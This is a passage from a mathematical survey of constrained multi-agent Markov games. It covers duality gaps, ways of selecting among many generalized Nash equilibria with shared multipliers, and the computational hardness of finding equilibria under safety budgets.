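For a single agent, the optimal reward is a concave function of the budget, so a straight line can touch it from above at any budget. Here the curve is flat and then bends upwards. A small budget doesn't raise the reward of independent agents, because when one occasionally chooses action 2, the other usually chooses action 1 and the reward is only 2. Once both choose action 2 often enough to coincide regularly, each further unit of budget raises the reward by more than the last. The lowest straight line above this curve runs from a reward of 3 at budget 0 to a reward of 4 at budget 1 and touches the curve only at those two points, so there is a gap for every budget strictly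 between 0 and 1.

Replacing tables of probabilities with neural networks or other parameterised policies does not always close the duality gap. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) accepts that the gap persists and defines a separate gap for the point where its algorithm converges. In the two-action example, any parameterisation that can approximate all product policies leaves the best feasible reward, the dual value and therefore the gap unchanged (author's calculation).

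### Two different prices for the same budget

The pair $p = q = 0.707$ satisfies the saddle-point theorem with a multiplier of 1.586, but the dual problem selects a multiplier of 1 and misses the pair. Both results are correct because the theorem and the dual problem impose different conditions on the Lagrangian.

With a multiplier of 1.586, the Lagrangian game pays each agent 3 if both choose action 1, about 2.414 if both choose action 2, and 2 if they differ. This is a coordination game with an equilibrium at each matching pair and a third in which the agents choose action 2 with probabilities $p = q = 0.707$. At the third, both actions earn each agent 2.293, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

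By moving together, the agents could raise the Lagrangian, including the budget term, from 3.086 at the equilibrium $p = q = 0.707$ to 3.793 when both always choose action 1. If both agents change their probability from the equilibrium by the same small amount $t$, up or down, the Lagrangian rises by $\sqrt2\,t^2$. The equilibrium is thus the lowest point along the diagonal $p = q$, although the Lagrangian does not change when only one agent moves (author's calculation).

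The playerwise theorem compares the equilibrium only with points that one agent can reach by itself, which lie on the horizontal and vertical lines through it in the square of possible pairs $(p,q)$. The dual problem compares it with the entire square. A policy can therefore pass the first comparison and fail the second. This can't happen with a single agent, because the two comparisons are then the same.

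Both multipliers are rates of improvement with respect to the budget. The derivative of $3 - 2\sqrt b + 3b$ is $3 - 1/\sqrt b$, so at $b = 1/2$ the best product policy would improve at a rate of 1.586 if the budget rose slightly. The dual multiplier, 1, is the slope of the straight line from 3 to 4, which is the rate of improvement for agents that could correlate their actions (author's calculation).

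An algorithm that maximises the joint Lagrangian $L$ cannot find the equilibrium $p = q = 0.707$, however carefully it adjusts the multiplier. When the multiplier is below 1, $L$ is largest when both agents choose action 2, and when it is above 1, $L$ is largest when both choose action 1. No multiplier makes $p = q = 0.707$ a maximum. The theorem can certify this equilibrium once another method has found it.

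### A claim that the gap is zero

Feng, Dorothy and Fu claim in their 2025 conference paper, *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, that strong duality holds for these games under a suitable Slater condition. They cite the negative result of Alatur and colleagues and present their condition as the way to recover duality.

Their setting is a discounted Markov potential game with one shared constraint. Each agent has its own stationary policy, and they define a Nash equilibrium as a product policy. They assume the strong Slater condition with a uniform margin $u > 0$. To test it for each agent, they treat all the others as a single opponent trying to maximise the cost and solve the resulting two-player game. If the agent can hold the cost below the budget against that opponent, the condition holds for that agent.

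The two-action example satisfies all these assumptions. The common reward is a potential, and either agent can bring the cost to zero by choosing action 1, so the condition holds with $u = 1/2$. Repeating the game with discounting changes only the scale. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a budget of 5, the best stationary product policy earns about 30.86, while the dual value is 35 (author's calculation). The claim is therefore false as stated for product policies.

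The error is in the convexity step. The proof describes each joint policy by the probabilities it gives to sequences of states and actions, notes that the Lagrangian is linear in these probabilities, and applies a minimax theorem. That theorem requires the set of available distributions to be convex. Feng and colleagues assert that it is, following an earlier proof by Chen, Ma and Zhou for correlated equilibria. In that setting, agents may correlate their actions, and a lottery between two permitted policies is also permitted. The two tied policies show that product policies lack this property. Slater's condition does not supply it, because it guarantees only that agents can get below the budget, not that independent agents can reproduce a lottery.

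Two other readings would make the claim true, but neither helps to find a GNE. The first allows the policies in the theorem to be correlated. Strong duality then holds in the two-action example, with primal and dual values both equal to 3.5, but the policy that attains this value is not a product policy. The second takes their dual problem exactly as written, with the maximum over policies that already satisfy the constraint. Duality then holds trivially at a multiplier of zero, with or without Slater's condition. However, the multiplier does not replace the constraint, which remains inside the maximisation, and their next lemma drops the constraint to obtain an unconstrained game.

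The theorem's being false does not settle whether their primal-dual algorithm works, so the algorithm's guarantee has to be examined separately. The convergence proof applies strong duality to a problem in which one agent's policy varies and the others stay fixed, and strong duality holds for that problem.

For agents with a common reward, a condition that closes the duality gap must remove any benefit from correlating their actions. Additive rewards, costs and transitions, as in the ARAT games of the previous section, meet this requirement because only each agent's own action probabilities in each state then matter. Any correlated stationary policy has the same reward and cost as the product policy with the same individual probabilities, so the best product policy attains the dual value (author's calculation). Additivity can hold for a shared limit on total emissions, but not for one on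 collisions.

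## Why there are usually many equilibria, and ways to select one

A shared budget usually gives a game many equilibria, because each agent can take only what the others leave. Once the agents have used up the budget, none of them can take more unless another takes less, and an agent that values its share does not want to take less. The same reasoning applies to other ways of dividing the budget, so those are equilibria too.

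Counting equations shows how large the set of equilibria tends to be. Suppose $N$ agents each choose one number and together use up one shared budget. There are $2N$ unknowns, a choice and a multiplier for each agent. There are only $N+1$ equations, one for each agent's best reply and one for the budget, so $N-1$ unknowns are left free. Two agents typically have a curve of equilibria, and three have a surface. If only one agent is responsible for the budget, there is only one multiplier and there are as many equations as unknowns, so the equilibria are typically isolated points (author's calculation).

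### All the equilibria of the two-action example

When both agents in the two-action example must keep $pq \le 1/2$, the equilibria are $(0,0)$, $(1/3,1/3)$ and every point on the curve $pq = 1/2$ with $p$ between 1/2 and 1. On the curve, the common reward is $4.5 - p - q$.

Inside the curve, both agents use both actions, so the multipliers must make each of them indifferent: $\lambda_1 = 3 - 1/q$ and $\lambda_2 = 3 - 1/p$. At the ends, one agent always chooses action 2, and a range of multipliers supports its choice (author's calculation):

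| $(p,q)$ | Reward | Cost | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1/3,1/3)$ | 2.667 | 0.111 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1/2,1)$ | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| $(0.6,0.833)$ | 3.067 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.333 |
| $(0.707,0.707)$ | 3.086 | 0.5 | 1.586 | 1.586 |
| $(1,1/2)$ | 3 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 2 |

Along the curve, the agent that chooses action 2 less often has the higher multiplier, because it would gain more from a small increase in the budget. The multipliers are equal only at the middle of the curve, where both agents choose action 2 equally often.

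### A zero-sum game without a value

The agents in that example agree on which equilibrium is best. In a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, the agents disagree whenever two equilibria have different payoffs. This doesn't happen in ordinary zero-sum games because all their equilibria give the same payoff, called the value of the game. Their equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, meaning that if each agent plays its part of a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium. A zero-sum game with a shared constraint can lose both properties.

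Suppose two agents choose $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, subject to the shared constraint $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. Agent 1 receives $x_1 - x_2$ and agent 2 receives $x_2 - x_1$. This is a one-state Markov game in which $x_i$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes a risk. If only one agent takes the risk, it wins 1 from the other. The constraint is a safety budget that limits the expected number of risks taken to 1.

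Each agent wants its own number to be as large as possible, so the equilibria are exactly the points with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. Agent 1's payoff at equilibrium is $2x_1 - 1$, which ranges from −1 to 1, so the game has no single value. Equilibrium strategies are also not interchangeable. If each agent plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, both choose 1 and the cost is twice the budget. If each instead plays its part of the equilibrium the other prefers, both choose 0 and either would gain by choosing a larger number.

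Moving first is also an advantage in this game. If agent 1 commits to $x_1 = 1$, agent 2 must choose 0 and agent 1 wins 1, but if agent 2 commits first, agent 1 loses 1 (author's calculation). In an ordinary zero-sum game, committing first is never better than seeing the opponent's choice and replying.

### Rosen's normalised equilibrium

Rosen's 1965 paper offers a way to narrow the choice, which is to fix the ratio between the agents' multipliers in advance. Give each agent a weight $r_i > 0$. A GNE is a normalised equilibrium for these weights if every shared constraint $j$ has a single number $\lambda_j \ge 0$ such that agent $i$'s multiplier is

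$$\lambda_{ij} = \frac{\lambda_j}{r_i}.$$

An agent with a larger weight has a smaller multiplier, so it is penalized less for the same safety cost. When the weights are equal, all agents have the same multiplier, which is the shared-multiplier rule.

If Rosen's existence conditions hold for the feasible set $C$ and the payoffs $u_i$, and the payoffs are also differentiable, the equilibria with equal weights are the solutions of a variational inequality. A point $x^*$ in $C$ solves it if

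$$\sum_i \nabla_i u_i(x^*) \cdot (x_i - x_i^*) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in C,$$

where $\nabla_i u_i$ is the rate at which agent $i$'s payoff changes with its own strategy. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in a Class of Convex Games*, use the same condition with costs in place of payoffs. They note that a solution exists when $C$ is also closed and bounded, and that every solution is a GNE. Such a GNE is called a variational equilibrium.

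The agents' multipliers are equal because the inequality makes $x^*$ maximise a single linear function over $C$. That maximisation problem has one multiplier for each constraint, and its optimality conditions separate into one condition per agent, all with the same multipliers. The fixed point in Rosen's existence proof, described earlier, also satisfies this inequality, so it is a variational equilibrium.

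*Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) uses an example from earlier work that shows how the variational inequality narrows the choice. One agent chooses $x$ to minimise $(x-1)^2$, the other chooses $y$ to minimise $(y-\tfrac12)^2$, and they share the constraint $x + y \le 1$. Every point on the line from $(1,0)$ to $(1/2,1/2)$ is a GNE. At $(1,0)$, the first agent is at its optimum, so giving up a little room would barely raise its objective, while the second agent's objective would fall at a rate of 1 per unit of extra room. The variational inequality rules this point out because it also considers moves in which both agents change. At $(3/4,1/4)$, both would gain from extra room at the same rate, 1/2, and this is the only variational equilibrium.

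When $C$ is not convex, the variational inequality and the shared-multiplier rule can disagree. In the two-action example, both payoffs rise at the rate 1.121 at $(0.707,0.707)$, so this point satisfies the inequality only if no feasible pair has a larger sum $p + q$. The pair $(1,1/2)$ has a sum of 1.5, which is larger than 1.414, so the inequality excludes $(0.707,0.707)$, the equilibrium with the highest reward. Only $(0,0)$ and $(1/3,1/3)$ remain (author's calculation). The shared-multiplier rule is therefore more useful for Markov games.

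### Does a shared-multiplier equilibrium exist?

A technique from the convex theory helps answer this for Markov games. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) adds a fictitious "dual player" who chooses the common multiplier. The real players then have Lagrangian payoffs and no coupling constraint.

Suppose the dual player in a finite discounted Markov game chooses a multiplier between 0 and a ceiling $\Lambda$ for each constraint, and receives the sum over constraints of the multiplier times the cost minus the budget. This enlarged game has an equilibrium in stationary policies by the usual fixed-point argument. At that equilibrium, the multiplier is 0 for any constraint with unused budget and $\Lambda$ for any violated constraint.

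Suppose the strong Slater condition holds with margin $\delta$, and no agent's total reward can vary by more than $R$. If a constraint were violated, an agent could switch to a reply that keeps every cost at least $\delta$ below its budget. Switching would reduce the agent's penalties by more than $\Lambda\delta$ and its reward by at most $R$. If $\Lambda > R/\delta$, the agent would gain by switching, which is impossible in equilibrium. All constraints and complementary slackness therefore hold, so by the saddle-point theorem of the previous section, the agents' policies are a GNE with shared multipliers (author's calculation). Only one agent needs to have such a safe reply for the argument to work.

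### Rosen's condition for uniqueness

Rosen also gave a condition under which each choice of weights selects exactly one equilibrium. The payoffs are diagonally strictly concave for the weights $r$ if, for any two different points $x$ and $y$ in $C$,

$$\sum_i r_i\,(x_i - y_i)\cdot\bigl(\nabla_i u_i(y) - \nabla_i u_i(x)\bigr) > 0.$$

With a single agent, strict concavity implies this inequality. With several agents, the inequality roughly means that each agent's own choice affects its incentives more strongly than the others' choices do.

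Uniqueness is proved by contradiction. Suppose $x$ and $y$ were two different normalised equilibria for the weights $r$. Each would satisfy the weighted variational inequality when compared with the other, and adding the two inequalities would make the sum above at most zero, which contradicts the condition. Current work often assumes strong monotonicity, a stronger condition under which the sum must be at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance between $x$ and $y$. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* uses this assumption to obtain a unique variational equilibrium.

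The game with targets 1 and 1/2 satisfies Rosen's condition, but a one-state game with finitely many actions violates it whenever some agent has two feasible replies to the same choices of the others. An agent's expected reward is linear in its own action probabilities. If $x$ and $y$ differ only in that agent's probabilities, the gradient of its reward with respect to those probabilities is the same at both points, so the sum in Rosen's condition is zero and the strict inequality fails.

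In the two-action example, if $p$ and $q$ differ by $\Delta p$ and $\Delta q$ between the two points, the sum is $-3(r_1+r_2)\,\Delta p\,\Delta q$. This is negative whenever both probabilities change in the same direction, whatever the weights, because each agent's incentive to choose action 2 grows with the other's use of it.

Penalising larger probabilities can restore the condition, but it changes the game. If we subtract $\tau p^2$ from the first agent's reward and $\tau q^2$ from the second's, the condition holds with equal weights only if $\tau$ is above 1.5. With a penalty that large, the agents never choose action 2, and $(0,0)$ is the only GNE (author's calculation).

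With several states, an agent's value can curve in its action probabilities, but it is not always concave. On the icy road from an earlier section, a reward for speeding on the ice would have the expected value $xy$, which curves upwards when $x$ and $y$ rise together. Using occupation measures makes the agent's own reward linear, so the strict inequality fails again. Rosen's theorem therefore generally does not apply to Markov games, even when the budget defines a convex set.

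### How much a shared multiplier selects

In the two-action example, the shared-multiplier rule leaves three equilibria: the midpoint of the curve, and the points $(0,0)$ and $(1/3,1/3)$, where both multipliers are zero. Any other fixed ratio of multipliers also leaves three, because each ratio selects one point on the curve and the two points off the curve satisfy every ratio (author's calculation).

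In the zero-sum game, the rule eliminates no equilibria when the weights are equal. Each agent gains at the rate 1 from raising its own number, so a multiplier of 1 supports every equilibrium, including the two endpoints. With unequal weights, only one normalised equilibrium remains, which is $(1,0)$ if agent 1's weight is even slightly larger than agent 2's and $(0,1)$ if it is slightly smaller (author's calculation).

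The junction from the first section is a third case. Suppose both vehicles must respect the near-miss budget of 0.1, and each goes at once if it is alone. Then every pair of probabilities that uses the whole budget is a GNE in stationary policies, and three of these equilibria have a shared multiplier. The table shows two of the three, and the other is the right-of-way equilibrium with the vehicles' roles swapped (author's calculation).

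| Probability of going (vehicle 1, vehicle 2) | Value to vehicle 1 | Value to vehicle 2 | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.1, 1)$ | 0.910 | 1.000 | 0.1 for both |
| $(0.12, 0.5)$ | 0.855 | 0.917 | 0.364 and 3.96 |
| $(0.209, 0.209)$ | 0.819 | 0.819 | 1.66 for both |

In the first row, vehicle 2 effectively has right of way. Vehicle 1 waits most of the time, even though both vehicles face the same penalty for a near miss. In the last row, the vehicles behave identically, and both do worse than in either of the other rows. Much of the time, both wait at once. A shared multiplier therefore does not imply that the agents share the waiting equally, and the equilibrium in which they do can be bad for everyone.

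### Arguments for a single price

The usual argument for a shared multiplier comes from economics. A multiplier is a shadow price, the amount by which an agent's reward would rise if the budget grew by one unit. *First-Order Algorithms for Nonlinear Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2022) explains that in economic models, multipliers are the prices of common resources, so they are equal for all players. For example, if agents could buy and sell parts of an emissions limit at a market price, each would trade until one more unit was worth that price to it. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour make the related point that equal multipliers give constraint violations a well-defined cost.

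The argument fits best when harms add up across agents. One plant can sell another the right to emit a tonne, but a collision involves both vehicles, and neither has a separate share to sell. A regulator could still charge every vehicle the same amount per near miss, but that alone would not bring about the intended equilibrium. In the zero-sum game, a charge of 1 per unit of risk leaves each agent indifferent among all its choices, so the agents could choose a pair that breaks the limit (author's calculation).

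A second argument for the rule is that it makes equilibria easier to compute. When a user requests a GNE, the modelling framework in *Solving equilibrium problems using extended mathematical programming* (2018) gives each agent a copy of the shared constraint with its own multiplier. For a variational equilibrium, it uses one copy and one multiplier. By the count at the start of this section, this removes the $N-1$ free unknowns, so the solutions are typically isolated. If the game has a potential and the feasible set is convex, an equilibrium can be found by ordinary optimisation. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) states that optimising the potential over that set gives a variational equilibrium.

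Isolated solutions also make it easier to predict how an equilibrium responds to small changes in the game. *Stability of Lagrangian Generalized Nash Equilibriums* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) studies this response for equilibria defined by their multipliers, including "consensus" equilibria, in which all players have the same multipliers for the shared constraints. One property it characterises is isolated calmness, which means that no other equilibrium lies nearby and that, after a small change in the game, any equilibrium close to the original is within a fixed multiple of the size of that change. If the agents' multipliers may differ, no point on the two-action curve has this property, because each has other equilibria arbitrarily close to it. With a shared multiplier, the midpoint $p = q = \sqrt b$ moves smoothly with the budget $b$ (author's calculation).

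Tang and Zhang also say that defining equilibria by multipliers selects a sensible solution from a potentially large set. In a finite Markov game, the selection comes from requiring the multipliers to be equal. Requiring only that they exist rules nothing out, because every GNE of such a game has them.

### The assumption in linear-quadratic games

Work on robots and vehicles often adopts the shared multiplier for these practical reasons. In *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty*, Ren, Salizzoni and colleagues (2025) study games in which positions and speeds evolve linearly, the noise is Gaussian and each agent minimises a quadratic cost. They replace a limit on the probability of collision with stricter linear limits on the expected trajectory. Because all agents share these limits, Ren and colleagues consider only games in which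 the agents' multipliers are equal. Their algorithm can then adjust one list of multipliers, raising those of violated constraints and recomputing the unconstrained equilibrium after each adjustment.

Ren and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, make the same assumption in the reverse problem, where an observer sees the agents' equilibrium policies and infers their objectives. The observer must separate each agent's objective from the effect of the constraint. For example, a car may turn sharply because its intended route bends or because another car is in the way. Ren and Kamgarpour first infer a combined term and then subtract the part due to the constraint, using one multiplier for all agents. They note that the conditions for this multiplier may have several solutions, so even a shared multiplier may not be unique.

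If the agents' actual multipliers differ, the observer can mistake a concession for a preference. Suppose the agents with targets 1 and 1/2 settle at $(1/2,1/2)$, so the first has given up half a unit and the second nothing. An observer who knows the quadratic form of the costs and assumes a common multiplier $\lambda$ infers the targets $x + \lambda/2$ and $y + \lambda/2$. Since $x = y$, these are equal for any $\lambda$, and the observer wrongly concludes that the agents have the same target (author's calculation).

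The constrained experiment by Ren and Kamgarpour could not reveal this kind of error because they generated the equilibria with the 2025 algorithm, which assumes equal multipliers. They closely recovered policies and trajectories in 100 random three-player games, which supports the method when that assumption holds but does not show whether independent agents reach such equilibria.

### Arguments against a single price

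A GNE does not require equal multipliers. In the two-action example, neither agent can gain by a permitted change of its own at $(0.6,0.833)$ or at $(0.707,0.707)$. Both pairs are stable in this sense, so the shared-multiplier rule needs some justification beyond stability.

The rule also depends on the units of each agent's reward. Doubling all of one agent's rewards leaves its choices and the set of GNEs unchanged, but it doubles that agent's multipliers. If the first agent's rewards double in the two-action example, the equal-multiplier point on the curve moves from $(0.707,0.707)$ to $(1,1/2)$. The first agent now always chooses action 2, and the reward in the original units falls from 3.086 to 3 (author's calculation). Equal multipliers are meaningful when all rewards are in the same units. When one agent's reward measures travel time and another's measures energy use, someone has to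 choose how to convert between them, and Rosen's weights are one way to state that choice.

Pustilnik and Borrelli object to treating the equal-multiplier solution as the default. They report that it is so standard that many papers do not mention the assumption, and that common solvers tend towards it even when the equations allow other solutions. Their method finds other equilibria by multiplying each agent's copy of the shared multiplier by a chosen positive factor. They interpret the factors as relative aggressiveness, with a lower factor letting an agent improve its own outcome at the others' expense.

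The main example is a one-step race. Car 1 has a lane to itself, and cars 2 and 3 share the other lane, with car 2 behind. Car 2 starts at 0.5 and has a target of 1.5. Car 3 starts at 0.75 and is rewarded for helping car 1 beat car 2 but penalized for any movement. Cars 2 and 3 share the constraint that car 2 must not pass car 3, and in equilibrium they can finish together at any position from 0.75 to 1.5. With equal multipliers on this constraint, they finish at 1.125, so car 3 incurs a movement penalty and lets car 2 advance. Car 3 would do better if both finished at 0.75, because it would avoid the penalty and hold car 2 back.

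This outcome also depends on making car 3 responsible for the gap behind it. If only car 2 must avoid running into the car ahead, the only equilibrium has car 3 staying at 0.75 and car 2 stopping there (author's calculation). Assigning the constraint to one agent can therefore leave a single equilibrium, so that no weights are needed to choose one.

### Who bears the burden of safety

All the equilibria that use the whole budget are equally safe by the constraint's measure, but they differ in which agent holds back. Under a shared constraint, an agent that already uses most of the budget is complying, and the others must hold back. This favors agents that commit and arrive early, as in the zero-sum game. In the example with targets 1 and 1/2, Pustilnik and Borrelli likewise find that each end of the line is the outcome one of the agents could obtain by moving first.

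A small change in the weights can also reverse the players' roles. In a simulated race between two cars on a curved track, Pustilnik and Borrelli find two kinds of equilibrium, which differ in which car cuts into the corner and which has to take the wider turn. As they vary the weight, a factor on one car's multipliers, the solution jumps from one kind to the other at a factor of about 10.

A designer can instead search over the factors for the equilibrium that is best by some outside measure, such as the lowest total cost to the agents, as Pustilnik and Borrelli propose. In the race, this selects the equilibrium in which car 3 stays still. For the targets 1 and 1/2, they report that it selects $(1/2,1/2)$, but this is an arithmetic error. The total cost is 1/4 at that point and 1/8 at $(3/4,1/4)$, which is the lowest on the line and is also the equal-multiplier solution (author's calculation).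 The criterion therefore selects the same equilibrium as the shared multiplier in this example, but a different one in the race.

Neither rule accounts for people outside the game who are exposed to the risk. In the two-action example, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1/2)$ both give the agents a reward of 3. The first never incurs the cost and the second incurs it half the time, so a pedestrian would clearly prefer the first, but a criterion based on the agents' rewards would rank them equally.

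## How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

The existence proofs in the earlier sections give no practical method for finding an equilibrium. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point without locating it, and a solver that minimises the single program for GNEs can get stuck at a local minimum. Probably no algorithm is fast on every game. Part of the difficulty is already present in games without constraints, and coupled constraints make only some kinds of game noticeably harder.

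### Two kinds of hardness

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size. The size of a finite Markov game is the number of digits needed to write down its rewards, costs, budgets and transition probabilities.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One such question is whether a social network contains $k$ people who all know one another. A proposed group is easy to check, but no known method quickly finds one in every network that has one. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP.

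Finding a GNE under the strong Slater condition is unlikely to be NP-hard, because a GNE then always exists and is easy to check. To check one, we fix the other agents' policies, solve each agent's linear program and compare the result with the agent's current reward. A typical NP-hardness proof would translate every network into a game in which any GNE reveals whether the network contains a group of $k$ mutual acquaintances. For a network with no such group, the GNE would be a short proof that there is none. Most researchers doubt that all such networks have short proofs, so they do not expect such a translation to exist.

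Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1994 for search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by an argument about paths. A huge set of points is joined by arrows, with at most one arrow coming into each point and at most one going out. One known point has an arrow going out but none coming in. If we follow the arrows from there, we can never return to a point we have visited, because that point would need an extra incoming arrow. Since there are finitely many points, the path must end, and the task is to find its end or the end of any other path.

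The difficulty is the number of points. A small program computes the neighbours of any point, but with labels of 100 binary digits there are about $10^{30}$ points, and the path may pass through a large share of them. PPAD consists of the search problems that a computer can translate efficiently into this search problem. A problem is PPAD-hard if solving it efficiently would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Approximate versions of the fixed-point problems behind equilibrium theorems are in PPAD.

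*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) describes PPAD as the most studied complexity class in algorithmic game theory and notes that its hardest problems are widely believed to have no polynomial-time algorithms. Nobody has proved this, so the PPAD-hardness results below rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if the belief is correct.

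### What games without constraints contribute

A Markov game with one state and stationary policies is a matrix game, in which each agent picks an action once and a table gives the rewards. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game is PPAD-complete even with two agents, when the allowed error shrinks polynomially with the number of actions. If we add a cost that is always zero, the GNEs are exactly the Nash equilibria and the strong Slater condition holds. Finding a GNE is therefore PPAD-hard even when the constraints rule out no policies.

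Letting the agents correlate their actions makes the problem easier. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a common device draws a joint action and sends each agent its part, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to follow its own policy instead. In a matrix game, this requirement is linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so a linear program finds an equilibrium.

That advantage disappears in Markov games if the correlated policy must be stationary. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that earlier work had shown computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium to be PPAD-complete with two agents who take turns. When only one agent acts in each state, a correlation device has nothing to correlate, so a coarse correlated equilibrium is effectively a Nash equilibrium. The hardness might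 therefore have come from the turn-taking.

In July 2026, Farina and colleagues showed that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete in two-agent games with a single controller, where both agents can affect the rewards but only one affects the transitions. This holds even with two actions per agent and a fixed discount factor. If the equilibrium conditions must hold from every state, the problem is hard for errors up to a fixed constant. If they need to hold only on average over the starting state, hardness at constant error depends on an unproved hypothesis, but the result doesn't need that hypothesis when the permitted error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game.

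The proof builds a logical circuit out of states. Each variable is a state, and the second agent's probability of choosing one of its two actions there encodes whether the variable is true or false. The second agent earns 1 for matching the controller's action, so it copies the controller whenever the controller is nearly certain to choose a particular action. The controller's payoff depends on which state comes next, and the proof arranges the transitions so that the controller prefers the action that represents the correct output of a logic gate. An equilibrium then gives every variable a value consistent with its gates. Since the circuit can contain loops, finding consistent values is itself PPAD-complete.

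The difficulty depends on what information the policy may use. If the policy may vary with time, the agents can compute a coarse correlated equilibrium by working backwards from a distant final step. In single-controller games, they can also use a random draw at the start to select a stationary policy for each agent and keep those policies throughout. Farina and colleagues note that simple learning rules find such an equilibrium efficiently. It is not a stationary correlated policy, because the initial draw links the agents' actions in different states. Separately, coupled constraints can make computing correlated equilibria PPAD-complete as well.

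Agents that learn separately face a related limit. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single policy in hindsight. In matrix games, efficient learning rules make every agent's average regret shrink to zero. Foster and colleagues proved that, unless PPAD problems are easy, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve this in every two-agent Markov game when the agents use independent policies that depend only on the current state and step. This holds even for a central algorithm that is given the whole game and chooses every agent's policies.

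The proof turns a matrix game into a Markov game so that any short sequence of low-regret policies yields an approximate Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. A similar result holds for three agents with policies that use the whole history, under a slightly stronger assumption. If the algorithm has to learn the game by playing it, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of agents, regardless of whether PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time.

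### Finding a feasible joint policy

With constraints, the first task is to find a joint policy that satisfies them. This is easy in a finite Markov game with a single shared cost. If the agents minimise that cost as a team, they face an ordinary Markov decision process, which has a deterministic optimal policy. Because this joint policy is deterministic, it is also a product policy. It is feasible if its cost is within the budget, and otherwise no feasible policy exists, because every other policy costs at least as much (author's calculation).

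Computing an equilibrium can be NP-hard when there are several shared costs. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite a 1986 hardness result by Witsenhausen for two players and bilinear constraints, which are linear in each player's strategy when the other's is fixed. Expected costs in a one-state game with two players have this form.

The question about mutual acquaintances shows why the problem is hard (author's calculation). Suppose two agents each choose one person from a network, picking person $v$ with probabilities $p_v$ and $q_v$ respectively. For each person, a constraint requires $p_v \le q_v$. Since both sets of probabilities sum to one, they must be equal. One more constraint limits an expected cost to $1/k$, where the cost is 1 if the two chosen people are the same or do not know each other, and 0 otherwise.

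If the network contains $k$ people who all know one another, both agents can choose uniformly among them. They then pick the same person with probability $1/k$ and otherwise pick two acquaintances, which exactly meets the budget. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies that the agents cannot meet the budget if the network has no such group. Deciding whether this game has a feasible joint policy is therefore as hard as finding such a group. This holds for any rewards, even with only one state and two agents.

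The strong Slater condition removes this obstacle when the constraints are shared. One can fix any policies for all agents but one, then solve the linear program for the remaining agent's CMDP. The condition guarantees that this agent has a feasible reply, and because all agents have the same constraints, the resulting joint policy is feasible for everyone. The argument only requires one agent to have a feasible reply to every combination of the others' policies (author's calculation), but the network game has no such agent. Without this guarantee, an algorithm may need a feasible policy as an input, and Jordan and Kamgarpour assume one in their method.

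The same shortcut does not work for player-specific constraints, because one agent's reply may push another over its limit. In fact, finding a feasible joint policy can then be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Take any two-agent matrix game with rewards $u_1$ and $u_2$, and give agent 1 a constraint for each of its actions $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_1(a, a_2) - u_1(a_1, a_2)\bigr] \le \varepsilon.$$

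Together, these constraints require agent 1's policy to be within $\varepsilon$ of its best reply under $u_1$. Agent 2 has the corresponding constraints. The strong Slater condition holds, because an exact best reply always leaves a slack of at least $\varepsilon$. Yet the feasible joint policies are exactly the approximate Nash equilibria of the original game, so finding a feasible joint policy is PPAD-hard whatever rewards the agents now have (author's calculation).

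If the strong Slater condition holds, the problem stays in PPAD when the goal is a GNE rather than just a feasible policy. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) proves that approximate quasi-variational inequalities, in which the set of permitted alternatives changes with the point being tested, are in PPAD. A GNE can be written in this form by letting the point list every agent's occupation measure. Each agent's permitted alternatives are then the occupation measures that satisfy its conservation law and budgets, given the others' policies.

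Their theorem allows tiny constraint violations, which may be unacceptable for a safety budget. To keep the solution within the original budgets, a designer can lower them by slightly more than the permitted violation before solving the problem. By the bound on multipliers from the saddle-point section, lowering every budget by $\eta$ reduces the total reward from an agent's best reply by at most $\eta R/(\delta - \eta)$, where $R$ is the range of its total reward and $\delta$ is the original Slater margin. Finding an approximate GNE is therefore PPAD-complete, like finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium, for finite discounted games with a known margin and positive starting probability in every state (author's calculation).

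### What coupling adds to zero-sum games

Zero-sum games, by contrast, are easy to solve without constraints. A linear program solves a zero-sum matrix game with two agents, and Shapley's iterative method quickly approximates the value of a discounted zero-sum Markov game when the discount factor is fixed. Any hardness in a constrained zero-sum matrix game must therefore come from the constraints.

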